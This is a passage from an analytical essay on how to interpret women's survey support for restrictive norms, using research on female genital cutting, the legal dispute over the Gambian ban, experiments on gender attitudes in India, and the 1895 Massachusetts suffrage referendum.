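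In this village, a public promise is still useful, but it can't end the practice, because 30 families don't want to stop on any terms. It also matters which families are persuaded to sign up, because even an impressive ceremony has no effect if the only families who join are the 30 who would have stopped anyway.

### A rule among women

Mackie's account also depends on mothers cutting their daughters so that they can marry. In *Dynamics of change in the practice of female genital cutting in Senegambia*, Shell-Duncan and colleagues (2011) tested this in Senegal and The Gambia with 300 long interviews, 28 group discussions and a survey of 1,220 women. They found that marriage usually mattered only indirectly, through worries about virginity. Being cut mainly affected a woman's standing with other women. It showed them that she had learned to respect her elders and deserved a place in their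 circle. Younger women gained friends and allies this way, and older women gained authority.

The social pressure to be cut resembles Kandiyoti's patriarchal bargain, in which a woman submits when young and exercises authority when old, but here women decide whether to accept her. That could explain why women in Guinea and Sierra Leone oppose the practice less than men do. If women fear rejection by other wives more than they fear staying single, a promise by young men to marry uncut women won't reassure them much, and campaigners would need the support of grandmothers.

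The two accounts predict different things about a woman who marries into a community that practises cutting. If the purpose is to find a husband, she no longer needs it, but if the purpose is to be accepted by his mother and sisters, the pressure may begin at the wedding. Shell-Duncan and colleagues still agree with Mackie that families depend on one another's choices and have to change together. They disagree with him mostly about which people have to be involved in that change.

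Both motives came up when Somji interviewed five Gambians. People in the Gambia say that an uncut woman will be promiscuous and that a cut woman is fit for marriage. The cutters are respected older women who often stay close to the families of the girls they have cut and advise them on health and marriage. Five informants are too few to show which motive is more common.

### Films and milder forms

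Efferson's team had found disagreement about cutting within Sudanese communities, and some of the same researchers tried to use it to change attitudes. In *Changing cultural attitudes towards female genital cutting*, Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016) produced four versions of a film about an extended family. One was a family drama that did not mention cutting. In the other three, relatives also argued about whether to cut the family's girls, focusing on health and religion, marriage prospects, or all of these. The researchers showed the versions to randomly chosen groups. To avoid asking people to state an opinion, they measured attitudes with an implicit association test, which times how quickly a person links uncut girls with good or bad words.

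All three films about cutting improved attitudes towards uncut girls, and the one that combined the arguments had the most lasting effect. Random assignment makes it likely that the films caused the change. But the follow-up was short, and a parent who is quicker to link an uncut girl with a pleasant word might still have his daughter cut. The results suggest that outsiders don't always have to bring new values to a place where people already disagree.

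Gulesci and colleagues considered another route in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, which deals with Somalia. Almost all Somali women have undergone cutting, and many parents have moved from infibulation, the most severe form, to a milder one that they call sunna. Whether this helps to end the practice depends on what families do next. Suppose that the severe form costs a family 3 in harm to its daughter and the milder form costs 1.5. Being one step away from what everybody else does costs 1 in disapproval, and being two steps away costs 5. While everyone uses the severe form, a family's costs are:

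Severe: 3

Milder: 1.5 + 1 = 2.5

None: 0 + 5 = 5

Each family prefers the milder form, though none would stop altogether. Once every family has switched, staying with the milder form means a loss of 1.5 and stopping means a loss of only 1, so the practice ends in two steps. But if parents think the milder form does very little harm, say 0.5, they switch to it more readily and then stay with it, because stopping would still mean a loss of 1. A campaign that presents the milder form as safe could therefore speed up the switch but keep families from stopping altogether.

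Parents in The Gambia may hear that message. Defenders of the practice there, including the Supreme Islamic Council, distinguish "female circumcision", which they consider part of Islam, from "mutilation". A hospital director's evidence to the country's Supreme Court gives some reason to doubt that the distinction protects girls. According to The Point's *Medical expert warns* (2026), he said that women with the mildest of the main types were 2.6 times as likely as uncut women to need a Caesarean section, close to the 2.7 times for the types that include infibulation. However, labour did get longer with the more severe types.

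### Support that people hide

Where cutting is illegal, a woman may hide her support for it from an interviewer to avoid trouble. In *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting in South Central Ethiopia*, Gibson and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,620 Arsi Oromo adults, partly with a list experiment, in which people reveal only how many statements they agree with. Few men or women said they supported cutting when asked directly. The list experiment showed substantially more support, both for cutting daughters and for choosing cut brides for sons.

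People who had been to school hid more of their support than people who hadn't, so asking only the direct question would have exaggerated how much schooling turned people against cutting. Older people, who have the most influence over such decisions, were the strongest supporters and also tended to hide their support. De Cao and Lutz ran another list experiment among Ethiopian women in *Sensitive Survey Questions* (2018) and also found that some understated their support.

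In these Ethiopian communities, some people rejected cutting in public but supported it in private. Pluralistic ignorance can therefore hide support for a norm, although the term usually describes people who praise a norm in public and reject it in private. A campaign that announced how few people had openly defended cutting would have misled residents about what their neighbours wanted.

The Gambian figures may have the same problem. Women's stated support fell by 19 points between 2013 and 2020, but in 2015 the government made it a crime to carry out or encourage the practice, so some women may have been wary of admitting their support. But the authorities didn't enforce the law in those years, and many Gambians assumed that it had lapsed. The share of women who had been cut hardly moved, from 75 to 73 per cent, but most of them had been cut long before 2013, so this is weak evidence about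 recent behaviour.

### The dispute over the Gambian ban

President Yahya Jammeh, whom many Gambians remember as a dictator, introduced Gambia's ban on female genital cutting, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. In August 2023, a court convicted Yassin Fatty and two mothers under the ban, which provoked a fierce reaction. A prominent imam publicly paid their fines. Almameh Gibba, a member of parliament, then introduced a bill to repeal the ban, and in March 2024 only 4 of the 47 members present opposed it at its second reading. After four months in committee, parliament rejected the bill in July by 34 votes out of 53.

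Somji credits the reversal to lobbying by Gambian women's groups, testimony from women who had suffered from the practice, a study trip to Cairo for about 30 members, and donors' private threats to withdraw money. Neither vote is good evidence of what Gambian women wanted, since only 5 of the 58 members of parliament are women. A recent Afrobarometer survey of Gambian men and women found 46.8 per cent in favour of repealing the ban and 44 per cent in favour of keeping it.

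Gibba and seven other plaintiffs then went to the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban violates religious and cultural freedom. According to Bass, the plaintiffs include Yassin Fatty, the Women's Association for Islamic Solidarity and Gambian Women Are Free to Choose. In April 2025, the court ruled that it could hear the case (Dem, 2025, *Supreme Court to hear FGM suit*).

That December, a housewife named Mariama Njie testified for the plaintiffs. She had inherited the work of cutting from her mother and grandmother and did it for about 15 years, until the ban. Sambou reports in *Supreme Court Hears Testimony of Former FGM Practitioner in Landmark Challenge* that she told the judges she had been cut herself, had given birth to seven children without difficulty and had never seen a serious complication. She also said she had sometimes cut 30 or 40 girls in a day and had kept no records. Under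 questioning, she accepted that the girls had not consented and that the state had a right to protect children.

Most of the organised support for the ban also comes from women. One of the leading campaign groups, GAMCOTRAP, has opposed cutting since 1984, and the Female Lawyers Association has joined the court case. Jaha Dukureh, who founded another group, saw her baby sister bleed to death after the procedure. Africanews' *'Everything was removed'* (2026) quotes Mariama Fatajo, a 28-year-old activist who suffered such severe injuries in childbirth that she doesn't want any more children. taz's *Genitalverstümmelung in Gambia* profiles Fatoumata Jabbie, who used to help at the ceremonies and had all four of her daughters cut because she thought it was right. She now blames herself every day and wants the practice to end, at least in her family.

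Each side says the other speaks for somebody else. Critics of the women's groups that oppose the ban suspect that religious organisations pay for the groups' protests and bring in schoolgirls to join them. The groups that defend the ban take money from foreign donors, which their opponents regard as proof of a Western plot. But both sides may need money to be heard, and a woman can accept a bus fare or a grant for a cause she already believes in. Yassin Fatty took the bakery money and kept cutting, so it is hard to argue that someone else controls her.

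The women's experiences are sincere evidence too, but they are a poor measure of the harm. If 5 per cent of uncut women need a Caesarean section and the risk is 2.6 times as high for women who have been cut, 13 per cent of cut women need one and 87 per cent don't. Njie could easily have had seven straightforward births and still be wrong about the danger. Comparison is also difficult where almost every woman has been cut, as in the Upper River Region, where 97 per cent have. In the Associated Press' *Meet Gambia's fathers fighting against female genital cutting*, Maimuna Baldeh, a mother there, says of her years of severe menstrual pain, "I thought it was normal." She connected it with cutting only when her daughter had the same pain and a doctor explained the cause. If a pollster had asked her earlier whether the practice harmed women, she might honestly have said no.

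Her husband has since joined one of more than 30 fathers' clubs that campaign against cutting. Their founder started them after talking to women who wanted to give up the practice but felt they couldn't make that decision in their own families. Knowing how many women support or oppose cutting wouldn't be enough for these women, because a husband or an older relative could overrule them.

Gambian courts have struggled to enforce the ban. In May 2026, a judge acquitted three women accused of causing an infant's death by having her cut (Ceesay, *No Case to Answer*, 2026). The state opened its defence of the law in the Supreme Court on 8 July 2026 (allAfrica, *National Assembly Officer Testifies Before Supreme Court in Case Challenging Constitutionality*, 2026) and called its medical witness soon afterwards. On 30 November, during a separate dispute over the chief justice's appointment, the judiciary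 indefinitely postponed all Supreme Court hearings planned for the next ten days (The Point, *GBA demands hearing of CJ's appointment case as Supreme Court suspends proceedings*). That could delay a ruling on the ban, which remains in force while the judges consider it.

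## How attitudes change when options, schooling and media change

A single poll can't show which of the five processes led a woman to agree with a restriction, but a second poll might, if her options have widened in a known way in between. Suppose that the clinic in the invented country offers jobs to all the wives nearby, pays them into accounts that only they can use, and has rooms for any who need to leave home. The processes predict different answers when the pollster comes back:

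| Why she agreed | What her new options should do to her answer | What else might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Slow change, over years, as she gets used to a choice she had stopped thinking about | Meeting women who live differently |
| Bargain | Quick change, once her own income replaces what she got for complying | Her husband failing to keep his side |
| Conviction | No change | Argument, or a new reading of her religion |
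| Misjudged opinion | No change from the options alone | Learning what her neighbours think, which could work within days |
| Convention | Change only if other families change too | A joint promise |

These predictions are harder to test because polls measure only overall agreement with a norm. If agreement falls from 60 to 50 per cent within a year, the women who changed their answers may have supported the norm as part of a bargain, while the others may believe in it or not have had time to adjust. If agreement stays the same, the women may all believe in the norm, or there may have been too few jobs to affect their answers. A good test therefore needs a comparison group, several years of follow-up and separate results for women and men.

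### Wages paid to the woman who earned them

*On Her Own Account* (Field, Pande and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when women control their own wages. The study covered 5,851 couples in 197 village clusters in northern Madhya Pradesh, India, where a government scheme offers rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Women could take part, but their wages usually went into an account owned by the male head of the household. In the comparison villages, 70 per cent of women said their husband had the main say over whether they worked.

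In randomly chosen clusters, the researchers helped women open their own bank accounts. In about half of these clusters, they also arranged for the women's wages to go straight into the accounts, and in some they gave women a short lesson in using them. The main comparison is between women who got all three and women who got only the account. Both groups had accounts, so any difference should come from controlling the money and knowing how to use the account.

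The women who received direct payment and the lesson did more paid work, scoring 0.11 standard deviations higher on an index of several measures. If scores follow a bell curve, that increase would move a woman from the middle of the comparison group to a score higher than about 54 per cent of that group.

Three years after the programme began, the researchers asked about norms. In one question, they presented two similar families, one with a wife who worked for pay and one with a wife who stayed at home, and asked which woman was the better wife and mother. Women with direct payment and the lesson viewed working women more favourably, by 0.10 standard deviations. Their husbands' own views hardly differed from those of other husbands, but both women and men expected less disapproval from the community, by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations.

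These results partly fit a bargain, because women's opinions changed when the money came to them, while their husbands' didn't. However, the researchers measured norms only once, so the women might have changed their minds within weeks or only after years of working. Women who had never worked for the scheme before changed their opinions most. They also had the largest rise in paid work, at 0.21 standard deviations, and Field and colleagues think that working changed how they saw a woman's role. That sounds more like adaptation wearing off, or learning, than a bargain. The drop in expected disapproval also suggests that some couples had misjudged their neighbours.

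Most women's opinions probably stayed the same. In the comparison villages, 23 per cent of women agreed that "women cannot go out to work", and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would reduce that to about 20 per cent. The full effect may be larger, since the researchers signed up only a little over half of the women who were meant to be paid directly, and the government began a similar drive in the comparison villages in 2017. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that support for a restriction will vanish once women have their own money.

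### Twenty hours of lessons

A school programme in the Indian state of Haryana set out to change pupils' opinions directly, whereas giving women bank accounts changes what they can do and lets them draw their own conclusions. The organisation Breakthrough ran 27 classes of 45 minutes over two and a half years, beginning when the pupils were about 12 or 13. In one class, pupils listed who did each chore at home, and the facilitator asked whether the pattern was fair. Thirteen of the 15 facilitators were men, because the job involved travelling between villages and restrictions on women's movements made it hard to hire them.

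Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2021), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, compared 150 randomly chosen schools that held the classes with 164 that didn't, surveying about 14,000 pupils. A few months after the last class, 29.9 per cent of the answers in the programme schools favoured a restrictive or unequal view, compared with 35.4 per cent in the other schools. The classes had therefore changed about 16 per cent of the answers that would otherwise have been restrictive:

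(35.4 − 29.9) / 35.4 ≈ 0.16

The classes made students' attitudes 0.18 standard deviations more egalitarian on the researchers' index, and the effect was still 0.16 two years later. By then it was twice as large for boys (0.22) as for girls (0.11). Girls had less room to change, since in schools without the classes they were already half a standard deviation more egalitarian than the boys.

Behaviour also changed more among boys. They reported doing more housework, but girls didn't report doing less, and only boys gave their older sisters more encouragement to go to college. Boys are free to do more housework, but girls may have to answer to their parents if they do less. The classes also made girls about 8 percentage points more supportive of women's employment without changing what they thought their community believed. Some of these girls will have changed their opinion but still expected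 trouble if they acted on it. A poll that asked only about their opinions would have made their lives look freer than they were.

Pupils who had spent 20 hours with a facilitator also knew which answers he would have liked. To check whether this influenced their responses, Dhar and colleagues had asked everyone at the start about implausible virtues, such as never being irritated when people ask for favours. Pupils who claimed many of these virtues gave more egalitarian answers in general, but the programme had no larger effect on them than on other pupils. This suggests that the measured effect did not come from a general desire to make a good impression. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that pupils without that tendency simply repeated what the class had taught.

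The measures that relied less on what pupils said gave weaker results. After the programme, girls were 3.1 percentage points more likely to apply for a college scholarship, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. Only 15 per cent of pupils in the comparison schools telephoned to sign a public petition against dowry, and the figure in the programme schools was not clearly higher. Two implicit association tests, like those used with the Sudanese films, found no effect. These results make the survey answers less convincing, though the petition doesn't show that the new attitudes were fake, because a teenager might sincerely oppose dowry and still not want her name in the local newspaper.

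The fact that a lesson changes students' attitudes doesn't show that its message is right. Dhar and colleagues cite a study of Chinese students whose textbooks promoted communism, and who later expressed more support for their government and more doubt about free markets. The Haryana experiment shows that many restrictive opinions were loosely held, since a class every three weeks could change some of them. Well-run lessons in wifely obedience might have shown that egalitarian opinions were loosely held too.

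Persuasion doesn't always work, even on a small scale. *Changing Family Attitudes to Promote Female Employment* (Dean and Jayachandran, 2019) tested whether a video for families or a guided conversation with relatives would help kindergarten teachers in the Indian state of Karnataka stay in their jobs. Neither made the women noticeably more likely to stay. These families had already let a woman take the job, so the most resistant families were probably missing from the experiment, and the rest may have needed childcare more than persuasion.

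### Cable television

Television can show a woman other ways of living without an instructor telling her which is better. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) uses repeated surveys of the same households in rural India over three years, during which some villages got cable. When cable arrived, women reported more autonomy, accepted wife-beating for fewer reasons and were less likely to want their next child to be a son. Some of these changes were as large as the difference between women whose education differed by about five years.

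Because cable was not assigned to villages at random, Jensen and Oster compared villages that got cable with themselves before and after it arrived. They argued that attitudes in those villages had not already been changing faster than elsewhere. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis with the original data and reproduced most of the results, but disagreed with Jensen and Oster about how to interpret them.

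Their most serious doubts concern wife-beating. The survey asked whether each of six reasons justified it, and women accepted 0.16 fewer reasons on average once their village had cable. A third of that fall came from one item. Jensen and Oster had described it as being about a wife whose family fails to provide money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money or spends it on herself. Without that item, the fall was 0.11 and only marginally significant. The share of women who rejected beating for every reason did not change, so the usual DHS headline figure, which counts anyone who accepts at least one reason, would not have shown any effect of cable.

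The effect also depended heavily on schooling. Women with some education accepted 0.32 fewer reasons after cable arrived, while women with none, who made up 54 per cent of the sample, accepted only about 0.06 fewer. Lack of access can't fully explain the difference, because in villages with cable, 83 per cent of women without schooling whose household owned a television watched it at least once a week. Perhaps they watched different programmes, or found it harder to imagine themselves in the lives they saw.

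Only 21 of the 180 villages got cable during the survey. Iversen and Palmer-Jones calculate that a study of this design would often miss effects this modest, which also makes a significant result more likely to be a fluke. If the change among educated women is real, its speed is evidence about its cause. Most people who have adapted to a restriction over decades probably wouldn't stop supporting it within a year, and cable doesn't give a wife an income that would let her end a bargain. A quick change is easier to explain if she had misjudged what other people think, or if she learned from television which opinions sound respectable. In the second case, perhaps only her survey answers would change.

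### Women at the head of the village council

Quotas for women in Indian village councils exposed people to women leaders in person, a more concrete experience than seeing women on television. In West Bengal, a rotating system required randomly chosen councils to have a woman as chief. Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2008) studied the effects on villagers' opinions and votes in *Powerful Women*. The sample included 6,642 men and 6,568 women (Gender Action Portal, *Powerful Women*).

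Beaman and colleagues report that in villages that had never been required to have a female chief, people rated an imaginary woman leader as less effective than a man, even when the researchers described their performance identically. Experience with a real female chief removed this bias and weakened stereotypes about what women should do in public life and at home. Villagers still preferred male leaders, even though their beliefs about what women can do had changed.

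Women's opinions hardly changed. Women had been less biased than men to begin with. They also knew less about local politics and took less part in it, so many may barely have noticed who was chief. The policy mostly changed men's opinions, which an average across all villagers would have obscured.

Villagers rated their first female chief as less effective than a man, but not their second. After ten years of quotas, women were more likely to stand for and win seats open to both sexes in places where the previous two chiefs had to be women. Someone who polled these villages during the first woman's term might have concluded that the policy was making people more hostile to female leaders. A poll about tastes alone would also have missed the change in how people voted.

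### National trends and the gap between schooled and unschooled women

The experiments changed one thing in a few hundred places. Repeated national surveys cover far more people, but everything else in a country changes at the same time. The DHS Program's *Trends in Men's Gender Attitudes* compares at least three surveys in each of 26 countries between 2000 and 2022. Men became less likely to justify wife-beating in 18 of them. In six of the countries, it also compares men with women, and women were more accepting at every point. In Ghana, the figures were:

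| Year | Women who accepted at least one reason | Men who accepted at least one reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 49% | 32% |
| 2008 | 37% | 21% |
| 2014 | 28% | 13% |

In Ghana, women's acceptance fell by 21 points and men's by 19. The parallel fall suggests that something affected both sexes, such as a law, a campaign, more schooling or a growing sense of which answer is respectable. If women had mainly been ending bargains as their incomes rose, men would have had no obvious reason to change their answers at the same pace.

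Attitudes can also become more restrictive. In Madagascar, the share of men who justified wife-beating rose from 8 to 29 per cent between the first two surveys and was 28 per cent in the third. A jump that large might reflect a change in the interviews, but the third survey shows that it wasn't a single odd result. The share of men who said they alone decided on major purchases rose by 3 points in Indonesia over the period, but fell from 72 to 21 per cent in Tanzania. In the Bangladeshi villages where researchers asked about fish farming, women's support for full-time work fell within two years. A developer who assumes that majority support for restrictive norms will always fade will sometimes be wrong.

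Schooling is the most popular explanation for the long decline, and attitudes do differ widely by education. Gallup Pakistan (2026) analysed DHS data and found that 45.4 per cent of less-educated Pakistani women accepted at least one reason for wife-beating, compared with 16.2 per cent of women with at least 12 years of education. This gap does not by itself show that 12 years of school would lower the first group's rate to that of the second.

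But the two groups differ in other ways. Parents who keep a daughter in school until 18 tend to be richer and may already be less strict, so she might have rejected wife-beating even if she had left at ten. Strict parents may take a daughter out of school to marry her off, in which case the norm causes the lack of schooling. Educated women may also be better at recognising the answer an interviewer wants, as the list experiment on cutting in Ethiopia suggested. Each of these would produce a gap even if nothing in the classroom changed anyone's mind.

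Even if schooling caused the entire gap, it would take a great deal of schooling to change the national figure. Overall, 41.6 per cent of Pakistani women accepted at least one reason. If everyone without 12 years of education counts as less educated, the share *e* of women with 12 years or more must satisfy:

45.4 × (1 − *e*) + 16.2 × *e* = 41.6

This gives *e* ≈ 0.13. Doubling that share to 26 per cent would lower the national figure only to about 38 per cent. Ghana's fall of 21 points in 11 years is much larger, and extra schooling alone is unlikely to explain a change of that size.

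In *Education as Liberation?*, Friedman, Kremer and colleagues (2011) studied a Kenyan programme that offered merit scholarships to girls in randomly chosen schools. It raised test scores and led more girls to attend secondary school. Young women from these schools were later less likely to accept domestic violence. Because the schools were chosen at random, at least some of the link between schooling and attitudes appears to be causal. The women also became less accepting of political authority and more inclined to see political violence as legitimate. Education seems to have made them more willing to question what they were told, but they didn't always reach the conclusions a development agency would have wanted.

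### Being glad afterwards

Suppose the invented country abolishes the permission rule against the wishes of the 600 women who supported it. Ten years later, the pollster interviews the same women again, and 500 say they are glad the rule is gone. The government would naturally feel vindicated. Nussbaum relies on similar evidence when she observes that women who gain the central capabilities don't want to give them up.

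The philosopher Dana Howard, in *Transforming Others* (2015), questions this way of justifying decisions made for other people, which she calls "You'll be glad I did it" reasoning. A decision can change the values of the person it affects. The 500 may have adapted their preferences again, this time to freedom. If abolishing the rule helped make these women dislike it, their later approval was partly a product of the decision and can't justify the decision by itself.

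Suppose a neighbouring country with the same opinions had no such rule and introduced one, and 400 women in every 1,000 opposed the change. If 333 of those 400 are glad of it ten years later, about 83 per cent of the women who objected have changed their minds, the same share as in the first country. Approval after the fact would then show only that people get used to things. If 120 of the 400 have changed their minds, or 30 per cent, the difference between the countries needs an explanation, and a likely one is that living without the rule suited women better.

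Some women's approval of a change can be checked against the values they held before it. A wife may have supported a rule against wives working because she thought that the neighbours would shun her family and that her children would go hungry while she was out. If she takes a job and finds that the neighbours stay friendly and her children eat better, she has reason to be glad by her old standards as well as her new ones. In Madhya Pradesh, the husbands' own beliefs about women's work did not change, but they came to expect less disgrace from it. If that expectation was correct, their earlier fears were mistaken even by their own standards. A woman who comes to value independence for its own sake may also have learned something, but she can't show that from her earlier values.

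A woman's approval is also stronger evidence when she could easily have withheld it. The Madhya Pradesh researchers measured women's independence in banking with an index that included whether they wanted their wages paid into their own accounts. Women who had received direct payment and the lesson scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on that index. Some of them may just have grown attached to an arrangement they already had. A better test would offer each of these women the chance to send her wages back to her husband's account without having to explain why, and offer women whose wages still went to their husbands the same chance to switch to their own accounts. If few of the first group switched and many of the second did, habit could not explain the difference, because it should discourage both groups from switching.

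The permission rule is also asymmetric in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's later feelings. Without the rule, a wife can still ask her husband before she takes a job, but under it she can't safely stop asking. A woman who cares only about her own marriage therefore loses little when the rule goes, but someone who believes that every wife should ask does lose something, because she wanted to live among people who keep the rule and can't bring that about by keeping it herself.

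## Women's movements and survey majorities as rival authorities

Women who want every wife to follow the permission rule have a reason to organise, and so do women who want the rule abolished. Suppose an association of 3,000 women in the invented country campaigns against the rule and says it speaks for the country's women. Its opponents reply that 60 per cent of women told a pollster they agree with the rule. The AI assistant's developers have to decide which side to believe.

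The poll gives a better picture of the country because it includes widows, farm workers and women who would never go to a meeting. But each of them gave a quick answer, alone, to a question somebody else had written. The association's members have argued about the rule for years, they know the law, and some have lost jobs or marriages over it. They also chose to join, and an association founded to defend the rule would be unanimous too, so their unanimity shows nothing about other women.

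If the association says that most women want the rule gone, a good survey can prove it wrong. But the survey can't disprove a claim that the rule traps women in violent marriages, because that claim is about the rule's effects, and many of the women who answered may never have seen a woman trapped this way.

### What women learn by organising

The main argument for trusting the association on the second kind of claim is standpoint theory. Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminist philosophers developed it from Marx's idea that workers could come to understand capitalism better than factory owners did. Applied to the permission rule, it has four steps:

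1. A wife who depends on her husband has to study what he wants, while he can get by without knowing what she wants. She therefore sees more of how the rule works than he does.
2. Alone, she may still explain it wrongly. When he turns down the clinic job, she blames his temper or something she said.
3. She meets other wives and learns that their husbands refused too, for the same reasons.
4. The wives try to change the rule, and find out from the reaction who benefits from it.

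On this theory, being a woman isn't enough, because much of the knowledge comes from the third and fourth steps. In 1975, for example, women in Ithaca, New York, met to support a former Cornell University employee who had left her job because of her boss's advances. They found that many of them had been through something similar and named it "sexual harassment". A pollster would have struggled to ask about it a year earlier, when it had no common name.

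Violence against women seems to have become a political issue in a similar way. Vine's *Feminist movements primary drivers of change on violence against women* quotes a summary of Laurel Weldon's research on 36 stable democracies between 1974 and 1994, which found that strong, autonomous women's movements, run by women independently of parties and the state, were the first to raise the issue. GSDRC's *Feminist mobilisation and progressive policy change* gives part of Weldon and fellow political scientist Mala Htun's explanation, which is that violence emerges as a primary concern when women meet to discuss their priorities as women. Autonomous groups can also put it at the top of their agenda more easily, and legislators find it hard to challenge established gender roles without such groups' support.

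In *The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change*, Htun and Weldon (2012) studied how feminist movements affected policy on violence against women from 1975 to 2005 in 70 countries, home to 85 per cent of the world's population. They concluded that feminist mobilisation in civil society accounted for the differences between countries, and that left-wing parties, women in government and national wealth did not. Weldon and Htun were slightly more cautious in a later article, *Feminist Mobilisation and Progressive Policy Change*, where they called feminist activism more important than those other factors.

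This is good evidence that movements influence governments, although countries where women can organise freely may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. It is much weaker evidence that the movements spoke for most women, because the outcome measured was government action, and an effective lobby can win a policy that few people want. Violence may also be a special case. A comment in Wu's *Searching for Gender Equality* points out that different gender issues involve different actors and interests. A movement that noticed violence first could be a poor guide to what women think about inheritance or veiling.

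Critics often say that women's movements consist of educated women from the capital who live on foreign grants. In The Gambia, opponents of the campaign against genital cutting say this about the campaigners. Standpoint theory gives the criticism some support, because it implies that a lawyer whose husband has never stopped her doing anything knows less about the permission rule than a farm worker whose husband has. But legal training helps people find out what a law does, and foreign funding doesn't make a claim false. Weldon and Htun also found that strong domestic movements use international agreements to put pressure on their own governments, which suggests that many of these women already wanted a change and looked abroad for help. Money can still alter a group's priorities. If donors will pay for a campaign about marriage law but not for a village well, a survey may be the only way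 to learn that most women would rather have the well.

Conservative women organise too. Swiss women founded a national federation against women's suffrage in 1959 and dissolved it only after men had voted for suffrage in 1971. The women in Cairo's mosque movement met regularly and studied together, and some defied their husbands or relatives, so they did much of what standpoint theory recommends. People who credit only feminist groups with special knowledge, because they think the other groups reached the wrong conclusions, are assuming the answer to the question in dispute.

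### Tests that leave out the conclusion

A developer who wants to learn from movements therefore needs tests that a group can pass or fail whatever it is campaigning for. Four seem reasonable:

- **Exposure:** do the members live under the rule, and would they bear the costs if the group got its way?
- **Exit:** can a member disagree openly, or leave, without losing her home, her job or her congregation?
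- **Independence:** has the group ever opposed the husbands, clergy, party, government or donors it relies on?
- **Openness to a count:** does the group ask other women what they think, and would it accept a fair and private count of their answers?

To guard against favouritism, one researcher could describe a group's members, money and methods without mentioning its aims, and a second could score the group from the description. A reference to mosques or law schools may still give the aims away.

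Exposure, exit and independence help show whether members know what the rule does and are free to say so. Only the count bears on whether other women agree with them. A small minority could pass all four tests if it was honest about being one.

### The Massachusetts referendum of 1895

Massachusetts women had been able to vote for school committees since 1879. In 1895, the legislature held a non-binding referendum, open to women, on whether they should also vote in town and city elections. *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (Acton Historical Society, 2016) gives the question as "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?"

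The organised opponents included many women. The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* traces them to a committee of 13 wealthy Bostonians, formed in 1882, who wrote petitions for men to read out to legislators. In May 1895, they founded a public association and urged women to stay away from the polls. They announced beforehand that women's silence would mean "opposition or indifference". The result was:

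| | Qualified to vote | Yes | No | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | about 575,000 | 22,204 (3.9%) | 861 (0.1%) | about 552,000 (96.0%) |
| Men | 560,802 | 86,970 (15.5%) | 186,976 (33.3%) | 286,856 (51.2%) |

Both sides claimed victory. Suffragists pointed out that 96 per cent of the women who voted had said yes, and their opponents pointed out that 96 per cent of women had not voted. The clergyman Lyman Abbott, in *Why Women do Not Wish the Suffrage*, wrote that about 96 per cent of the state's women were opposed or indifferent, and thought this was fairly typical of the whole country.

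Applied to the men of Massachusetts, Abbott's method gives the strange result that two-thirds of them either favoured votes for women or didn't care, because only a third voted no. Voting was also easier for men, most of whom would have come to the polls anyway to choose a governor. A woman who had not already registered for school elections had to appear before the registrars and answer their questions to vote in a referendum that couldn't change the law. The local newspaper called five women who did this in South Acton "brave ladies". Women who opposed suffrage also had to register as voters to say that women shouldn't vote, though a few in Concord reportedly did so.

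Very different populations could have produced these figures. Suppose that half of the 575,000 women wanted the municipal vote. The turnout would then have been:

Supporters: 22,204 / 287,500 ≈ 7.7 per cent

Opponents: 861 / 287,500 ≈ 0.3 per cent

If only a tenth of them wanted it, the turnout would have been:

Supporters: 22,204 / 57,500 ≈ 39 per cent

Opponents: 861 / 517,500 ≈ 0.2 per cent

Opponents had been told to stay at home, so a tiny turnout among them is believable in both cases. The ballots show that at least 22,204 women wanted the vote enough to turn out and ask for it, but they show very little about the rest. A random sample of 1,000 women would have been far more informative, but nobody conducted such polls in 1895.

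By 1915, when Massachusetts men voted on women's suffrage again and rejected it by about two to one, the women's association against suffrage had grown much larger. The association's president, Katharine Balch, claimed 36,761 members in *Anti-Suffrage Essays* (1916), including cooks, housemaids and dressmakers as well as doctors and lawyers. Ernest Bernbaum, who introduced the book, wrote that suffragists had no right to speak for their sex because even by their own figures they included only 5 to 10 per cent of the state's women. Balch's association was no more representative by this measure, since its members would have made up 6.4 per cent of the women qualified to vote in 1895 and a smaller share of the larger population of 1916.

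Suffrage would affect the women in both movements, but the anti-suffrage leaders had less to gain from it than most. Their husbands were legislators, professors and businessmen, so they could often get a hearing without the vote. According to the National Park Service, some also feared the votes of immigrant, working-class and non-white women. Their independence is hard to judge, because they worked closely with an organisation of men who agreed with them. Alice George, another contributor to Bernbaum's book, held that the men of every social group represented its women "automatically and inevitably", which would mean that women needed neither a suffrage movement nor an association to oppose one.

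Each side also avoided a count when it expected to do badly. The anti-suffragists told women not to vote in 1895. In 1913, according to Bernbaum, the suffragists opposed a bill that would have let women vote on the question, because they knew how few would support them. Bernbaum was hostile to the suffragists, and after 1895 they had good reason to expect that their opponents would again count every absent woman as a no. Even so, their opposition to the bill makes it less likely that they were sure of a majority.

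In *Women Do Not Want It*, the suffragist Alice Stone Blackwell (1912) argued that suffragists didn't need a majority of women behind them. She wrote that a persistent few had won every earlier improvement in women's position, often against the wishes of other women. When Susan B. Anthony carried a petition in 1854 to let married women control their own wages, many women slammed the door on her and said they had all the rights they wanted. Everybody approved of such changes by 1912, so Blackwell thought women's indifference was no reason to refuse them the vote.

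Her examples show that women can be indifferent to a reform they later value. But she chose only causes that had succeeded, and persistent minorities have also campaigned for things that hardly anyone now misses. Dana Howard's objection also applies to the approval of 1912, since people may approve of a change partly because they have grown up with it. Many former anti-suffragists registered to vote in 1920. One explained that she hadn't believed in suffrage but was doing her political duty now that it had come, so her ballot is evidence that she accepted the change, but not that she was glad of it.

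### Two marches in Morocco

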